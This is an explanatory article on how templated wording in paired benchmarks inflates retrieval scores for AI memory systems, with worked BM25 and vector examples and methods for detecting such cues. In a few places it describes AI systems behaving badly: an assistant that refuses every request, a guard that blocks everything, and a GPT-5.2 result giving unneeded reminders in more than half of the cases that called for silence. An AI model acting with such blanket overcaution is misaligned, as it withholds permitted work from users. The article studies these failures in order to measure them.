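# Template artefacts in paired benchmarks: how repeated phrasing inflates retrieval results and how to test for it

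## What paired benchmarks measure and how templates get into them

A paired benchmark tests AI systems on pairs of nearly identical items. The items in each pair differ in one fact that changes the right answer or action. Researchers build these benchmarks to find out whether a system acts on that fact or on habit. In many of them, the system must first retrieve the fact from a store of notes or documents.

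Writing such items by hand is slow, so builders often generate them from templates, which are fixed sentence patterns with slots for names and values. Templates repeat phrases, and if a request shares a phrase with the note it depends on, a system can find the note by matching the phrase without using the note's content. Such shared wording is called a template cue, and the part of a measured result that is due to template cues is called a template artefact. A benchmark with a large template artefact overstates what the system can do, including how safe it is when the stored fact is an allergy or a safety rule.

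### Stores, requests and rankings

*Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of an assistant with long-term memory. The system writes what a user has told it into an external store. When a new request arrives, it ranks the stored entries by a relevance score and passes only the top few to a language model, which writes the answer. Because the model doesn't receive the entries that the ranking left out, its knowledge of medicine or cookery can't make up for a bad ranking.

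The gold entry is the one the system should retrieve, and every other entry in the store is a distractor. When each request has one gold entry, recall@k is the share of requests for which that entry is among the first k results. Some benchmarks have several gold entries per request and count the fraction found. In an example from *The Commercial Tax* (2026), a question has three gold passages, so retrieving two of them in the top five gives a recall@5 of 66.7%. A recall figure means little without the chance level for comparison. In a test from Huang's *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), each store held ten facts and the system could show three, so picking at random found the right fact 31.5% of the time.

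There are two main kinds of retriever. A lexical retriever ranks entries by the words they share with the request. The best-known one, BM25, gives rare shared words more weight. A dense retriever uses a neural network to turn each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 in the network Huang used). It then ranks entries by how similar their vectors are to the request's. Training gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, so a dense retriever can match a paraphrase that shares no words with the request.

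When Li and colleagues asked directly for a stored fact, with questions like "what am I allergic to?", a system with BM25 answered correctly 53.6% of the time and one with a small dense retriever 92.0%. They then made requests that depended on the fact but never named it, such as asking for a macaron recipe for a user with a tree-nut allergy (macarons contain almond flour). For these requests, the dense retriever retrieved the fact in 0.8% of cases and BM25 in 3.2%. These rates are low partly because Li and colleagues had deliberately removed every candidate item that was an obvious match for either kind of retriever. The model got 84.0% of the requests right when it was given the fact, so the requests themselves were not too hard for it.

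### Why the items come in pairs

In an invented example, a clinic's assistant has the note "Safety constraint: Dana is allergic to penicillin", and a doctor types "Given the safety constraint, draft Dana's amoxicillin order". Amoxicillin is a penicillin, so the assistant should hold back the order and raise the allergy. In the paired version, the request is the same but the note is "Safety constraint: Dana is allergic to pollen", so the assistant should draft the order.

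An assistant that always refuses gets the penicillin member right and the pollen member wrong, and one that always complies does the reverse. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but their pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which a system gets both members right, is zero. The assistant that always complies also has a high unsafe-action rate, which is the share of cases in which a system takes the action that the decisive fact rules out.

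Habits of this sort are common in real systems. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models volunteer a reminder when an earlier remark makes it necessary. In one example, a user mentions putting a cello in the boot of a taxi and, many turns later, writes that they have arrived. In the contrasting version, a turn in between removes the risk, and the model should not give a reminder. GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting gave the needed reminder in 98.16% of the plain positive cases, but it was right in only 43.94% of the cases that called for silence, giving an unneeded reminder in more than half of them. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, with 62.91% on the positive cases and 82.70% on the contrasting ones. A test with only the positive cases would have ranked GPT-5.2 far above GPT-4o and missed its unneeded reminders.

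Safety researchers pair items for the same reason. In *MEMBRANE*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) matched 320 harmful prompts with 320 harmless ones of similar wording, and scored each guard by the harmonic mean of its refusal rate on the harmful prompts and its pass rate on the harmless ones. A guard that blocks everything scores zero. Yes-or-no memory tests need the same balance, because without questions about absent objects such a test "collapses into a test of yes-bias" (*eMEM*, 2026).

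Varying the stored memory makes a benchmark paired only if the right action changes with it, as it does in Dana's case. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) runs one room-booking scenario under four memory conditions, but a calendar tool returns Room B every time, so the right action never changes. That design measures whether a stale memory does harm.

### Why builders use templates

A generator that fills in a template's slots can also produce the correct answers. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) tests whether business assistants detect that they are missing documents they have no permission to read. The benchmark has three scenario families, each with six task templates and four random seeds, which makes 72 tasks. For each task, the generator writes six short documents and the correct answer, so a program can score the system's reply field by field without a human judge. The generator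 can also produce new tasks if the old ones leak into training data. In some tasks it makes the hidden document visible, so that a system cannot win by always abstaining.

The alternative is to write items by hand, which takes less time than builders tend to assume. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) spent one to three minutes on most of the edited test items they wrote for *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. At that rate, a thousand items would take roughly 17 to 50 hours. Templates still allow more items and more certainty about the correct answer.

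Templates make benchmark text repetitive. Every fact in Huang's synthetic test has the form "The *slot* is *value*", and the whole environment can produce only 353 different strings. *Entity-Collision* (2026), a protocol for measuring how much a retriever adds to an agent's memory, also generates its entries from one fixed sentence. When that sentence was varied, the retriever that compares short runs of letters lost much of its advantage, and the paper calls it "template-bound".

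Using a language model to write the items does not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues had language models draft 1,000 items from public sources and instructed them not to name the stored fact or an obvious synonym in the indirect request. They still discarded 700 items after checking them with BM25 and a dense retriever.

### Three places where a template can leak

The most familiar leak is wording shared by the request and the gold entry. Dana's note and the doctor's request share the words "safety constraint" as well as Dana's name, so a lexical retriever will rank that note above "Dana prefers morning appointments" without relying on the drug names. If the note is reworded as "Dana came out in hives after penicillin" and the request as "Draft Dana's amoxicillin order", the task and the answer stay the same, but the two texts share only the name, which also appears in the note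 about appointments. A retriever that still ranks the hives note first must be using something about the drugs.

Tests of long-context models have had this problem for some time. In the needle-in-a-haystack test, a model has to find one sentence planted in a long text, and it can use literal matches between the question and the sentence to do so. *NoLiMa* is a version of the test whose questions and planted sentences share as few words as possible. Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap in their own benchmark and found that in three categories, over 94% of the pairs of early remark and later trigger shared no content words. In the category about following a user's rules, only 5% shared none, and models did unusually well there. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the shared words, which is plausible, but the category also requires a different kind of reasoning from the others, so the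 comparison does not isolate the effect of wording.

A template can also distinguish the gold entry from the distractors, whatever the request contains. Huang found this in an earlier version of the same benchmark, whose generator put a literal marker on every distractor. Huang measured the effect with the question "What is the value?", which names no fact, so a retriever could beat chance only by exploiting an artefact. With unmarked distractors and every fact kept in the store, the lexical retriever found the target 31.3% of the time. Restoring the marker raised this by 9.8 percentage points.

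The dense retriever did not need the marker to avoid the distractors. It reached 42.0% and returned no distractors, although they made up 30% of the store. The generator drew distractor topics from a separate vocabulary, and the network could distinguish the two vocabularies. Picking three of the seven remaining facts at random should succeed 42.9% of the time, very close to what Huang observed. A stronger retriever therefore does not protect against such artefacts here, and it may use a cue that a person reading the items would miss.

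The two leaks interact. The phrase "Safety constraint:" helps people find Dana's note only because the other entries in the clinic's store lack it.

Finally, a template can differ between the two members of a pair. Dana's twins avoid this, since only "penicillin" and "pollen" differ. Suppose the builder had written "Safety constraint:" before the penicillin allergy and "Note:" before the pollen allergy. An assistant could then reach a pair accuracy of 100% by refusing whenever it saw the first prefix, regardless of the allergen. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) describes a defence used while writing pairs of harmful and harmless requests, which is to keep a running list of words that recur on only one side. In *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026), a study of misogyny detection in mixed Hindi and English, a classifier that saw only six cue features reached an accuracy of 0.825 but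 was consistent across both members in only 0.589 of the pairs. Some of those cues are words of condemnation, which are part of what separates an insult from a protest against it, so not all of the 0.825 is artefact.

### From annotation artefacts to contrast sets

Serious study of such cues began with natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true, false or neither. For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task should be impossible without the premise, but the classifier got 67.0% right, against 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. Workers had habitually used "nobody"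 or "no" to write a contradiction, and made a sentence vaguer to write one that followed from the premise. Some of these habits probably came from the worked example in the instructions, which turned dogs in a field into "animals outdoors" and in effect served as an unintended template.

Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set into an easy part, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and a hard part, which it had not. The best of three full models scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. The overall score was inflated, but 72.7% is well above chance for a three-way choice, so the model had clearly learned something besides the artefacts.

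Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and beat the most-common-label baseline on six. One of the datasets was SPR, whose makers had generated its sentence pairs from general templates. The hypothesis-only model scored 86.57% on it, compared with 65.44% for the most common label and 80.6% for the best published system, which used both sentences. On DPR, another automatically generated dataset, the model scored 49.95%, exactly the baseline. DPR's makers had taken each sentence with an ambiguous pronoun and filled in the right noun once and the wrong noun once. Near-identical wording therefore appeared under both labels, which is probably why the wording revealed so little about the label. Together, the two results suggest that automatic generation helps a hypothesis-only model only when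 it produces patterns that correlate with the labels.

Gardner and colleagues turned that idea into a general method. Experts edit an existing test item slightly so that the right answer changes, and the item and its edited versions form a contrast set. Across ten datasets, models lost up to 25.7 points on the edited items. The largest loss was on DROP, a reading test with arithmetic, where the score fell from 79.9 to 54.2. The model got every item in a DROP contrast set right only 39.0% of the time. This measure, called contrast consistency, is the forerunner of pair accuracy. The researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets and lost only 0.4 to 6.8 points, which suggests that the edited items were not simply harder. Gardner and colleagues caution that failing a contrast set shows a model has not learned the distinction, but passing does not prove that it has.

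Pairing has a further limit when used for retrieval. Gardner and colleagues wanted edits small enough to keep any artefacts in the original item, so that those artefacts would point to the wrong answer in the edited version. In Dana's case, the retriever only has to find the right note, not choose an answer, and the phrase "safety constraint" leads it to that note in both twins. Pairing therefore doesn't expose the artefact.

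The older problem persists. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) replaced the crowd workers with language models and found that classifiers could still predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' sentences share some of the same patterns. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody" and "never" among the strongest signs of a contradiction in SNLI.

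Pair accuracy has also been criticised. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) compared it with the product of a model's accuracies on the two members of the pair, which is the value expected if the model's errors are independent. On a published set of edited film reviews, a DeepSeek model scored 0.955 on one side and 0.920 on the other. The product is 0.879, and the observed pair accuracy was 0.877. On the published counterfactual pairs in that study, the gap never exceeded 0.008 for any model, so pair accuracy added little to the two separate accuracies.

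## How shared wording raises a retrieval score

Template words in a request help a retriever only if they raise the gold entry's score more than the distractors' scores. The size of this difference depends on where else in the store the words occur, and for BM25 it is easy to work out by hand.

### A template word in BM25

BM25 adds up a contribution from each shared word. The extra weight for rare words comes from the main part of that contribution, the word's inverse document frequency, or idf:

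idf = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Here N is the number of entries in the store and n is the number that contain the word. BM25 multiplies the idf by a factor that grows with the word's count in the entry and shrinks as the entry gets longer. At the settings in *Off the Beaten Path* (2016), k1 = 1.2 and b = 0.75, this factor is 1 for a word that occurs once in an entry of average length. If each matching word occurs once in such an entry, the entry's score is the sum of those words' idf values.

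In a store of ten entries, a template word that only the gold entry contains has an idf of ln(1 + 9.5/1.5), which is 1.99. If all ten entries contain the word, its idf is ln(1 + 0.5/10.5), or 0.05.

In an invented example, a workshop's assistant has ten notes about a machinist called Omar, each of average length and containing his name once. One reads "Constraint: Omar has a pacemaker", and two others contain the word "welder", as in "Omar renewed his welder licence". A supervisor types "Given the constraint, book Omar on the welder". The pacemaker note is the gold entry, because a welder's magnetic field can disturb a pacemaker. The only words in the request that also occur in the notes are "constraint", "Omar" and "welder".

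The gold entry scores 1.99 for "constraint" and 0.05 for "Omar", a total of 2.04. Two of the ten notes contain "welder", which gives the word an idf of 1.48, so each welder note scores 1.53 with "Omar" included, and the gold entry ranks first. If the supervisor types only "Book Omar on the welder", the gold entry drops to 0.05 while the welder notes stay at 1.53. The gold entry then ties for third place with seven unrelated notes. The link between welders and pacemakers did not affect either ranking.

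If the builder had begun all ten notes with "Constraint:", the word would add 0.05 to every score for the supervisor's original request. The welder notes would lead by 1.57 to 0.09, the same margin as without the word, because all the notes are equally long. In a real store, entries vary in length, so the word would change the margins slightly. The length factor is 1.26 for an entry of half the average length and 0.71 for one of twice the average, so the shared word would separate two such entries by about 0.03, which would matter little unless their scores were nearly tied.

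Each word of a cue counts separately, so "safety constraint" in Dana's note would add 3.98 to the score in a ten-entry store where no other entry had either word. The score also depends on how the builder divides the entries into stores. If the builder merges 100 ten-entry stores into one store of 1,000, and each of the 100 gold entries contains "constraint", the word's idf is 2.30, compared with 6.50 for a word in only one entry. The cue still raises the gold entries above the other 900, but only content words can distinguish one gold entry from another.

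The version of the formula also matters. According to *Improving BM25 Code Retrieval Under Fixed Generic Tokenization* (2026), the search library Lucene uses the version above, while the classical one leaves out the "1 +". In a store of ten entries, the two give these values:

| Entries containing the word | idf with "1 +" | idf without "1 +" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.99 | 1.85 |
| 2 | 1.48 | 1.22 |
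| 5 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 0.15 | −1.85 |
| 10 | 0.05 | −3.04 |

In the classical version of BM25, a word that occurs in more than half of the entries lowers the score of every entry that contains it. If nine of Omar's ten notes began with "Constraint:", the prefix would lower their scores by 1.85 relative to the tenth. Two BM25 scores on the same templated benchmark may therefore differ only because they were computed with different software.

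Template words can also lower a score. In *Embeddings vs. Grep*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested search in code repositories, using the text of a pull request (a proposed change to the code) as the query for finding the files it edited. Many pull requests contain headings and checklists from a standard form. In the django project, BM25 returned the same files for almost every query because those files happened to match the form.

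Xue and colleagues then removed the form's text from a set of requests written in 2026. They measured results by nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the right files are nearer the top of the first ten. The dense retriever's lead over BM25 fell from 0.369 to 0.175, entirely because BM25 improved once the form's wording no longer steered it toward the wrong files.

### The same effect in a dense retriever

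For a dense retriever, the calculation needs a simplified model of the vectors. Suppose each vector has two perpendicular parts, one for the template and one for the content, so a template never resembles any content. In this invented case, the request and the gold entry both have a weight of 0.6 on the template and 0.8 on the content. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so each vector has length 1. The contents of the request and the gold entry have a similarity of 0.3. The distractor has no template part, and its content has a similarity of 0.5 to the request's.

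The gold entry's score is the template part plus the content part:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36 + 0.192 = 0.552

The distractor's score is 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.40, so the gold entry ranks first. Without the template, every vector is pure content, and the gold entry loses because it scores 0.3 and the distractor scores 0.5. The matching template phrase contributed 0.36 to the gold entry's score, and the template also lowered the distractor's score from 0.5 to 0.40 by taking up part of the request's vector. With these content similarities, any template weight above about 0.46 puts the gold entry first.

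If the distractor also contains the template, it scores 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68, which is higher than the gold entry's 0.552. As in BM25, a template in every entry adds the same amount to each score, so content alone determines the order. But the gap between the two entries shrinks from 0.2 to 0.128, because the template takes up part of every vector.

Other differences between entries can overturn a smaller gap more easily, which may partly explain why repetitive collections are hard to search. *RARE* (2026) tested retrieval on collections whose documents resemble one another. On a recall measure over the first ten results, the dense retriever Qwen3-8B scored 63.12% for patents, 47.44% for finance and 41.49% for law, where similarity between documents was highest. Three collections from different fields can't establish the cause, since legal questions may be harder for other reasons.

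The two-part vector is a simplification. A real network processes the template and the content together, so the prefix "Constraint:" may change how it represents "pacemaker", and the two parts need not be perpendicular. Rewording the template may not remove its effect, because a paraphrase can have a similar vector. The weights of 0.6 and 0.8 are also assumptions, and a network may give a template much less weight. The dense retriever that Xue and colleagues tested was largely unaffected by the pull-request form that caused errors in BM25.

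### How training teaches a retriever to use artefacts

Training determines how much weight a dense retriever gives to surface features. Such features lead some dense retrievers to rank passages written by a language model above human-written passages with the same meaning. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) trace much of this preference to the training data.

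Many dense retrievers learn by contrastive training. Each training example contains a query, a passage that annotators marked as relevant (the positive) and one or more other passages (the negatives). Training raises the positive's score relative to the negatives' scores. For the usual training objective, the best possible score for a passage d and a query q is, apart from a constant for each query,

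s(q, d) = ln [p_pos(d | q) / p_neg(d | q)]

The score compares how likely the passage is to appear as a positive for that query with how likely it is to appear as a negative. Huang and colleagues describe each passage by its semantic features m and its artefact features a, such as fluency. The score then splits into two terms:

s(q, d) = ln [p_pos(m | q) / p_neg(m | q)] + ln [p_pos(a | q, m) / p_neg(a | q, m)]

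The left term depends only on the query and the content. The right term disappears only if, among passages with the same content, the artefact is equally common in positives and negatives. Suppose that, among such passages, 60% of the positives and 30% of the negatives share a stylistic habit. The best scorer adds ln(0.6/0.3), or 0.69, to a passage with the habit and subtracts 0.56 from a passage without it. Using the habit lowers the training loss even though it has no bearing on relevance.

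This derivation assumes a scorer that can take any form and is trained on unlimited data. It shows why training rewards using artefacts, but not how strongly a real network will use them.

Huang and colleagues tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets that contain both human-written passages and language-model rewrites of them. They subtracted the model-written share of the top five results from the human-written share, giving more weight to higher positions. A negative value means the retriever tended to rank model-written text higher. For the five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels, the value was negative on every dataset, though not always significantly. The other eight showed no consistent direction.

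The retrievers in that comparison differ in more than their training labels, so Huang and colleagues also took three retrievers trained without relevance labels and trained them further on MS MARCO, a large set of labelled search queries. On the MS MARCO test set, one of them, Contriever, went from +0.280 to +0.012, losing nearly all of its preference for human-written text. The other two went from preferring human-written text to slightly preferring model-written text. Huang and colleagues call the shift consistent, but their results include exceptions. For example, Contriever moved toward human-written text on the HotpotQA dataset, going from −0.273 to −0.004.

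The labelled data contain the kind of artefacts the theory requires. MS MARCO passages marked as relevant are more predictable to a language model than the rest of the collection, and they use slightly rarer words. Model-written passages differ from human-written ones in the same two ways. However, the correlations between these properties and the retrievers' scores were at most 0.033 in size over about 57.6 million query-passage pairs, so predictability and word rarity can account for very little of the scores by themselves.

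Huang and colleagues ran a more direct test, training the same kind of network on MS MARCO and varying only the source of the negatives. The average preference was −0.023 when the negatives were passages marked as relevant to other queries, so that positives and negatives came from the same pool. It was −0.097 when they added one negative per query from the wider collection, chosen because it was easy to confuse with the positive, and −0.109 when they used only such negatives.

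Huang and colleagues ran a control to test whether the change came from the negatives being harder. They used BM25 to pick confusable negatives, but only from passages marked as relevant to other queries. The average preference was again −0.023, which suggests that the mismatch between the pools caused the change. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that changing the negatives can also change their topics and the number of relevant passages wrongly treated as negatives. They regard the relevance labels as a plausible contributor to the preference, but not its only cause.

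They also tried something close to deleting the template part of the simplified vector. They averaged the difference between the vectors of model-written and human-written passages and removed that direction from every passage vector. Over the 14 datasets, this cut the average preference to 13% of its original size for one retriever but only to 68% for another, so a single direction evidently doesn't capture the whole artefact. For one passage, the difference between the two versions pointed the opposite way from the average.

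These experiments concern properties of a passage that are largely independent of the query. They are most relevant to templates that distinguish gold entries from distractors, like the separate topic vocabulary in *What Should an Agent Remember?*, and they don't measure the effect of a phrase shared by the request and the gold entry. The theory does suggest a risk for benchmarks that come with training data. If the positives in the training half have the same template as the gold entries in the test half, a retriever trained on those positives can learn to give test entries higher scores for containing the template.

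### When formulaic wording is a real signal

Some real documents are full of fixed phrases, and a retrieval system that uses them may be working correctly. For example, when the Court of Justice of the European Union cites an earlier judgment, it points to a particular paragraph and usually quotes or closely paraphrases it. It also reuses set phrases such as "the Court has consistently held". A benchmark built from these judgments contains a lot of shared wording that its builders did not add.

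*Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval* (Mori, Yih and colleagues, 2025) used the court's citations to compare lexical and dense retrievers. Each query was a paragraph from 2019 to 2021, and the retriever had to find the paragraphs that the query cited among roughly 77,000 earlier ones. BM25 found 63.6% of them in the first five results, compared with 61.3% for OpenAI's Ada-v2, the best dense retriever without special training. Ada-v2 was slightly better at putting a cited paragraph first. A dense retriever trained on the court's earlier citations reached 68.6% and beat BM25 on all seven measures. The scores don't show whether that retriever learned some law or learned which formulas tend to recur in cited paragraphs.

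Mori and colleagues found that BM25's advantage over Ada-v2 was greater where the quotation was shorter. They compared requests for which both retrievers found every cited paragraph with requests for which BM25 found them all and Ada-v2 found none. The request and the cited paragraph shared an average of 56 three-word sequences in the first group and 42 in the second. Close quotation helped both retrievers, and Ada-v2 tended to fail when the quotation was a smaller part of a paragraph that also discussed something else. Because BM25 succeeded in both groups, the comparison can't show how wording affects the requests that BM25 gets wrong.

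The shared wording is legitimate evidence for someone who has a paragraph of a judgment and wants to find its source. But Mori and colleagues point out that lawyers looking for precedents rarely search with quotations or paraphrases of existing judgments, so scores based on citations may overstate how well a system would serve them. The overstatement may be especially large for a court whose language is as formulaic as this one's.

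### Would the phrase occur in use?

The legal case suggests testing any shared phrase by asking whether it would appear in the requests the system receives in use. If it would not, the part of the score that depends on it is an artefact; otherwise, that part may reflect a real ability. The answer depends on what the benchmark claims to measure, so the same phrase can be a signal for tracing a quotation and an artefact for legal research.

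In Omar's case, a supervisor who types "given the constraint" already knows there is one. The assistant is most needed when the supervisor has forgotten the pacemaker or never knew about it, and a request written then wouldn't contain the phrase. The 1.99 points that BM25 gives for "constraint" are therefore an artefact. The word "welder" passes the test, because nobody can book a welder without using that word or a similar one.

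Requests and the documents that answer them often share names and technical terms. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) attributes BM25's strong results on business questions to the exact terms in the questions, and BM25 stayed ahead of dense retrieval when the questions were paraphrased. These terms are part of the content, so removing them from a benchmark would make its requests less realistic.

Shared wording is harder to interpret when a language model writes the requests from the gold entry, as in *FormBench* (2026), a benchmark of patents on chemical formulations. *FormBench* reports that BM25's nDCG@10 rises from 0.1920 for the quarter of queries that share the least vocabulary with their passage to 0.5076 for the quarter that share the most. Some of the shared words are probably technical terms that a chemist would type. Others may appear only because the model was given the passage, which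 a chemist searching for it would not have. The difference between the quarters doesn't show how much each kind of word contributes, and queries with more overlap may also score higher because they are more specific.

For shared wording to help in real use, it has to occur in the stored notes as well as in the requests. Suppose the workshop's booking software adds "given the constraint" to every request. The phrase would help only if the workshop's real safety notes contained the word "constraint" and its other notes didn't. If every real note began with "Constraint:", the word's weight would fall to almost nothing. Wording that occurs in real requests can also hurt retrieval, as it did with the pull-request forms, where it led BM25 to the wrong files.

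Often only some real queries will contain the shared wording. In *What the Query Remembers*, Zouak, Mani and colleagues (2026) tested searches for classical Arabic poems by people who half remember them. They treat remembered wording as part of the task, since a real user may well recall a line. Of their 244 queries of this kind, 80 shared at least three consecutive words with the poem. BM25 put the right poem in the first five results for all 80 and for 62.2% of the other 164. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a large dense retriever, did so for 86.3% of the 80 and 64.6% of the 164.

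The two groups of queries might differ in other ways, so Zouak and colleagues added half a verse from the target poem to each of the 164 queries without a quotation. BM25 gained 37.8 percentage points, reaching 100%. The dense retriever gained 12.8 to 23.2 points, depending on which part of the poem the half-verse came from. Nothing else about the queries or their targets changed, so the added wording caused the gains.

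BM25 succeeded on 74.6% of all 244 queries and the dense retriever on 71.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. BM25's lead depends on how many queries contain a quotation. At the success rates measured for queries with and without quotations, the two retrievers would tie if about 15% of queries contained one, and the dense retriever would lead if fewer did. In the benchmark the share was 33%, because the people who wrote the queries had the poems in front of them and were free to quote. An archive whose users remember less would need to test the retrievers on a different mix of queries to find out which suits it.

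## Checking the items for template cues

A benchmark builder can look for template cues before running any of the systems under test. The checks below start with the easiest, which takes a few lines of code.

### Counting repeated phrases

Counting every sequence of two to six words in the benchmark and reading the most frequent ones can reveal template cues. It helps to count requests, gold entries and distractors separately, because a phrase affects the ranking only if it favours the gold entry. In Dana's clinic, "safety constraint" would be among the most frequent phrases in requests and gold entries and absent from distractors.

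A very frequent phrase can be harmless. *Caching for the Future* (Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether memory systems can tell when a stored fact has gone out of date. Its generator ends each of the 1,920 memories with "This was logged in checkpoint" and a code. That phrase would top any count of repeated phrases, but it can't help a system identify the gold entry because every distractor has it too.

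The count also indicates how few patterns a large benchmark is built from. *The Memory Trust Gap* has 150 scenarios in each of its two suites but only 33 template families per suite, so it resamples whole families, not single scenarios, when estimating uncertainty. *AstroMemBench* (2026), a memory test for spacecraft agents, makes 16 instances from each of 140 templates, so a cue in one template may affect all 16.

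Phrase counts miss cues other than repeated wording, such as a difference in length. They also miss a template that a language model has paraphrased differently each time.

### Measuring word overlap

The next check compares the request's overlap with the gold entry to its overlap with the distractors. The usual measure is the Jaccard coefficient, the number of different words that two texts share divided by the number of different words in both together:

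J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In the invented clinic example, the request is "Given the safety constraint, draft Dana's amoxicillin order", which has six words without "given" and "the". The gold entry, "Safety constraint: Dana is allergic to penicillin", has five without "is" and "to". They share "safety", "constraint" and "Dana", and contain eight distinct words in total, so the coefficient is 3/8. The distractor, "Dana prefers morning appointments", shares only "Dana" with the request, out of nine distinct words, so its coefficient is 1/9.

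| Wording | Request and gold entry | Request and distractor |
|---|---|---|
| "Given the safety constraint, draft Dana's amoxicillin order" | 3/8 = 0.375 | 1/9 = 0.11 |
| "Draft Dana's amoxicillin order", with the note about hives | 1/7 = 0.14 | 1/7 = 0.14 |

In the second row, the gold entry, "Dana came out in hives after penicillin", overlaps with the request no more than the distractor does. A real benchmark needs this comparison for every request and every distractor in its store, because an average can hide a few templates with a large gap.

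The coefficient gives every word equal weight, unlike BM25, and it falls as texts get longer. Adding ten words to Dana's original note would lower it from 0.375 to 0.17 without removing the cue. The overlap coefficient, which divides by the size of the smaller set of words, would fall only from 0.6 to 0.5. Neither measure distinguishes template words from content words, so someone still has to read the shared words and judge whether they would occur in use.

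### The overlap analysis in TriggerBench

Zhang and colleagues published an analysis of this kind for *TriggerBench*. For retrieval, the request is the trigger, the later message that should prompt a reminder. The gold entry is the user's early remark, and the distractors are the filler turns in between.

They measured word overlap after removing common words and words of fewer than four letters. They also measured the similarity of the texts' vectors and how often a dense retriever included the remark among the six earlier turns it returned. The last column below is an estimate of how often six random turns would include the remark, calculated from the average conversation length.

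| Category | Jaccard, remark and trigger | Pairs sharing no word | Similarity of trigger to remark | Similarity of trigger to filler | Remark retrieved | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking (e.g. an object left in a taxi) | 0.005 | 94% | 0.480 | 0.467 | 72.2% | 38% |
| Deadlines | 0.001 | 98% | 0.464 | 0.473 | 56.6% | 38% |
| Interrupted tasks | 0.002 | 96% | 0.489 | 0.428 | 100% | 59% |
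| Security shortcuts in code | 0.021 | 58% | 0.553 | 0.456 | 100% | 74% |
| The user's own rules | 0.139 | 5% | 0.627 | 0.516 | 95.5% | 32% |

Overlap stayed high in the category about the user's rules, where the remark and the trigger shared 2.7 words on average. This is hard to avoid because a message that breaks a rule about takeaway orders, for example, has to mention an order. The coding category had moderate overlap, since both texts may name the same function or file.

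For the other three categories, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the remark is no closer to the trigger than background conversation is. Their stated baseline is the similarity between the remark and the filler. But a retriever ranks turns by their similarity to the trigger, so the relevant comparison is between the table's two similarity columns. The gap between them is close to zero for state tracking and deadlines but 0.061 for interrupted tasks, even though 96% of those pairs share no words. This gap doesn't show up against their baseline because the remark in that category is very similar to the filler (0.650).

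The retriever also beat chance on state tracking and deadlines, so it can find remarks even when average overlap is low. It may have matched their content, or merely ranked the user's messages above the assistant's. But when Zhang and colleagues added an unrelated question to the trigger, retrieval fell to 24.1% for state tracking and 15.4% for deadlines, both below chance.

The table is also relevant to their explanation that shared words made the rule category easy for models. GPT-4.1 gave the needed reminder in 96.2% of the plain cases in that category, but it did equally well on interrupted tasks (96.4%), which had almost no shared words. When conversations were stretched to about 40,000 tokens (words or parts of words), its scores fell to 90.2% in the rule category and 73.2% on interrupted tasks. Shared words may therefore help in long conversations, but they aren't necessary for a high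 score in short ones.

### Classifiers that see only part of an item

A partial-input baseline is a model that is given items with something essential removed. For a paired benchmark, the builder can train a simple classifier to predict which member of the pair a request comes from, using the request alone. Chance is 50%, and a clearly higher score means that the requests contain clues to the answer.

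Dana's two requests are identical, so no classifier can score above 50% on them. *AstroMemBench* also has pairs with the same request and different histories. For such pairs, the builder can instead run the classifier on the stored notes, with the decisive words ("penicillin" and "pollen") blanked out. That would reveal a template that began one note with "Safety constraint:" and the other with "Note:".

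Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, ran a check of this kind on TruthfulQA, a test in which a model chooses between a true and a false answer to each of 790 questions. Their classifier classified each answer separately, without the question, using only six features such as length and number of negations. They kept both answers to a question on the same side of every split between training and test data, because otherwise the classifier could have been trained on one answer and tested on the other, similarly worded one.

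It labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, and 62.5% when Namjoo and colleagues removed the count of negations. They caution that TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, so true answers often have to be negative. The negations may therefore partly reflect what the answers say, not just how they are phrased.

The result for HaluEval QA, a test of invented answers, is easier to interpret. Namjoo and colleagues report an AUC of 0.973, meaning the classifier scored the correct answer higher in 97.3% of random pairings of a correct and an invented answer, compared with 50% expected by chance. Invented answers averaged 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3.

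The classifier should receive the items in the same arrangement as the systems under test. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined five public datasets for testing models that grade other models' answers in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. The datasets looked sound when predictors were given one answer at a time, but predictors given both answers together, as the graders are, recovered 55% to 67% of the labels from surface features alone.

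Chen and colleagues also found that a fix in RewardBench, one of the datasets, had created a new cue. Its builders had made sure that the preferred answer was never the longer one, so choosing the shorter answer was right for 59.7% of pairs. A builder who removes a cue should therefore run the classifier again.

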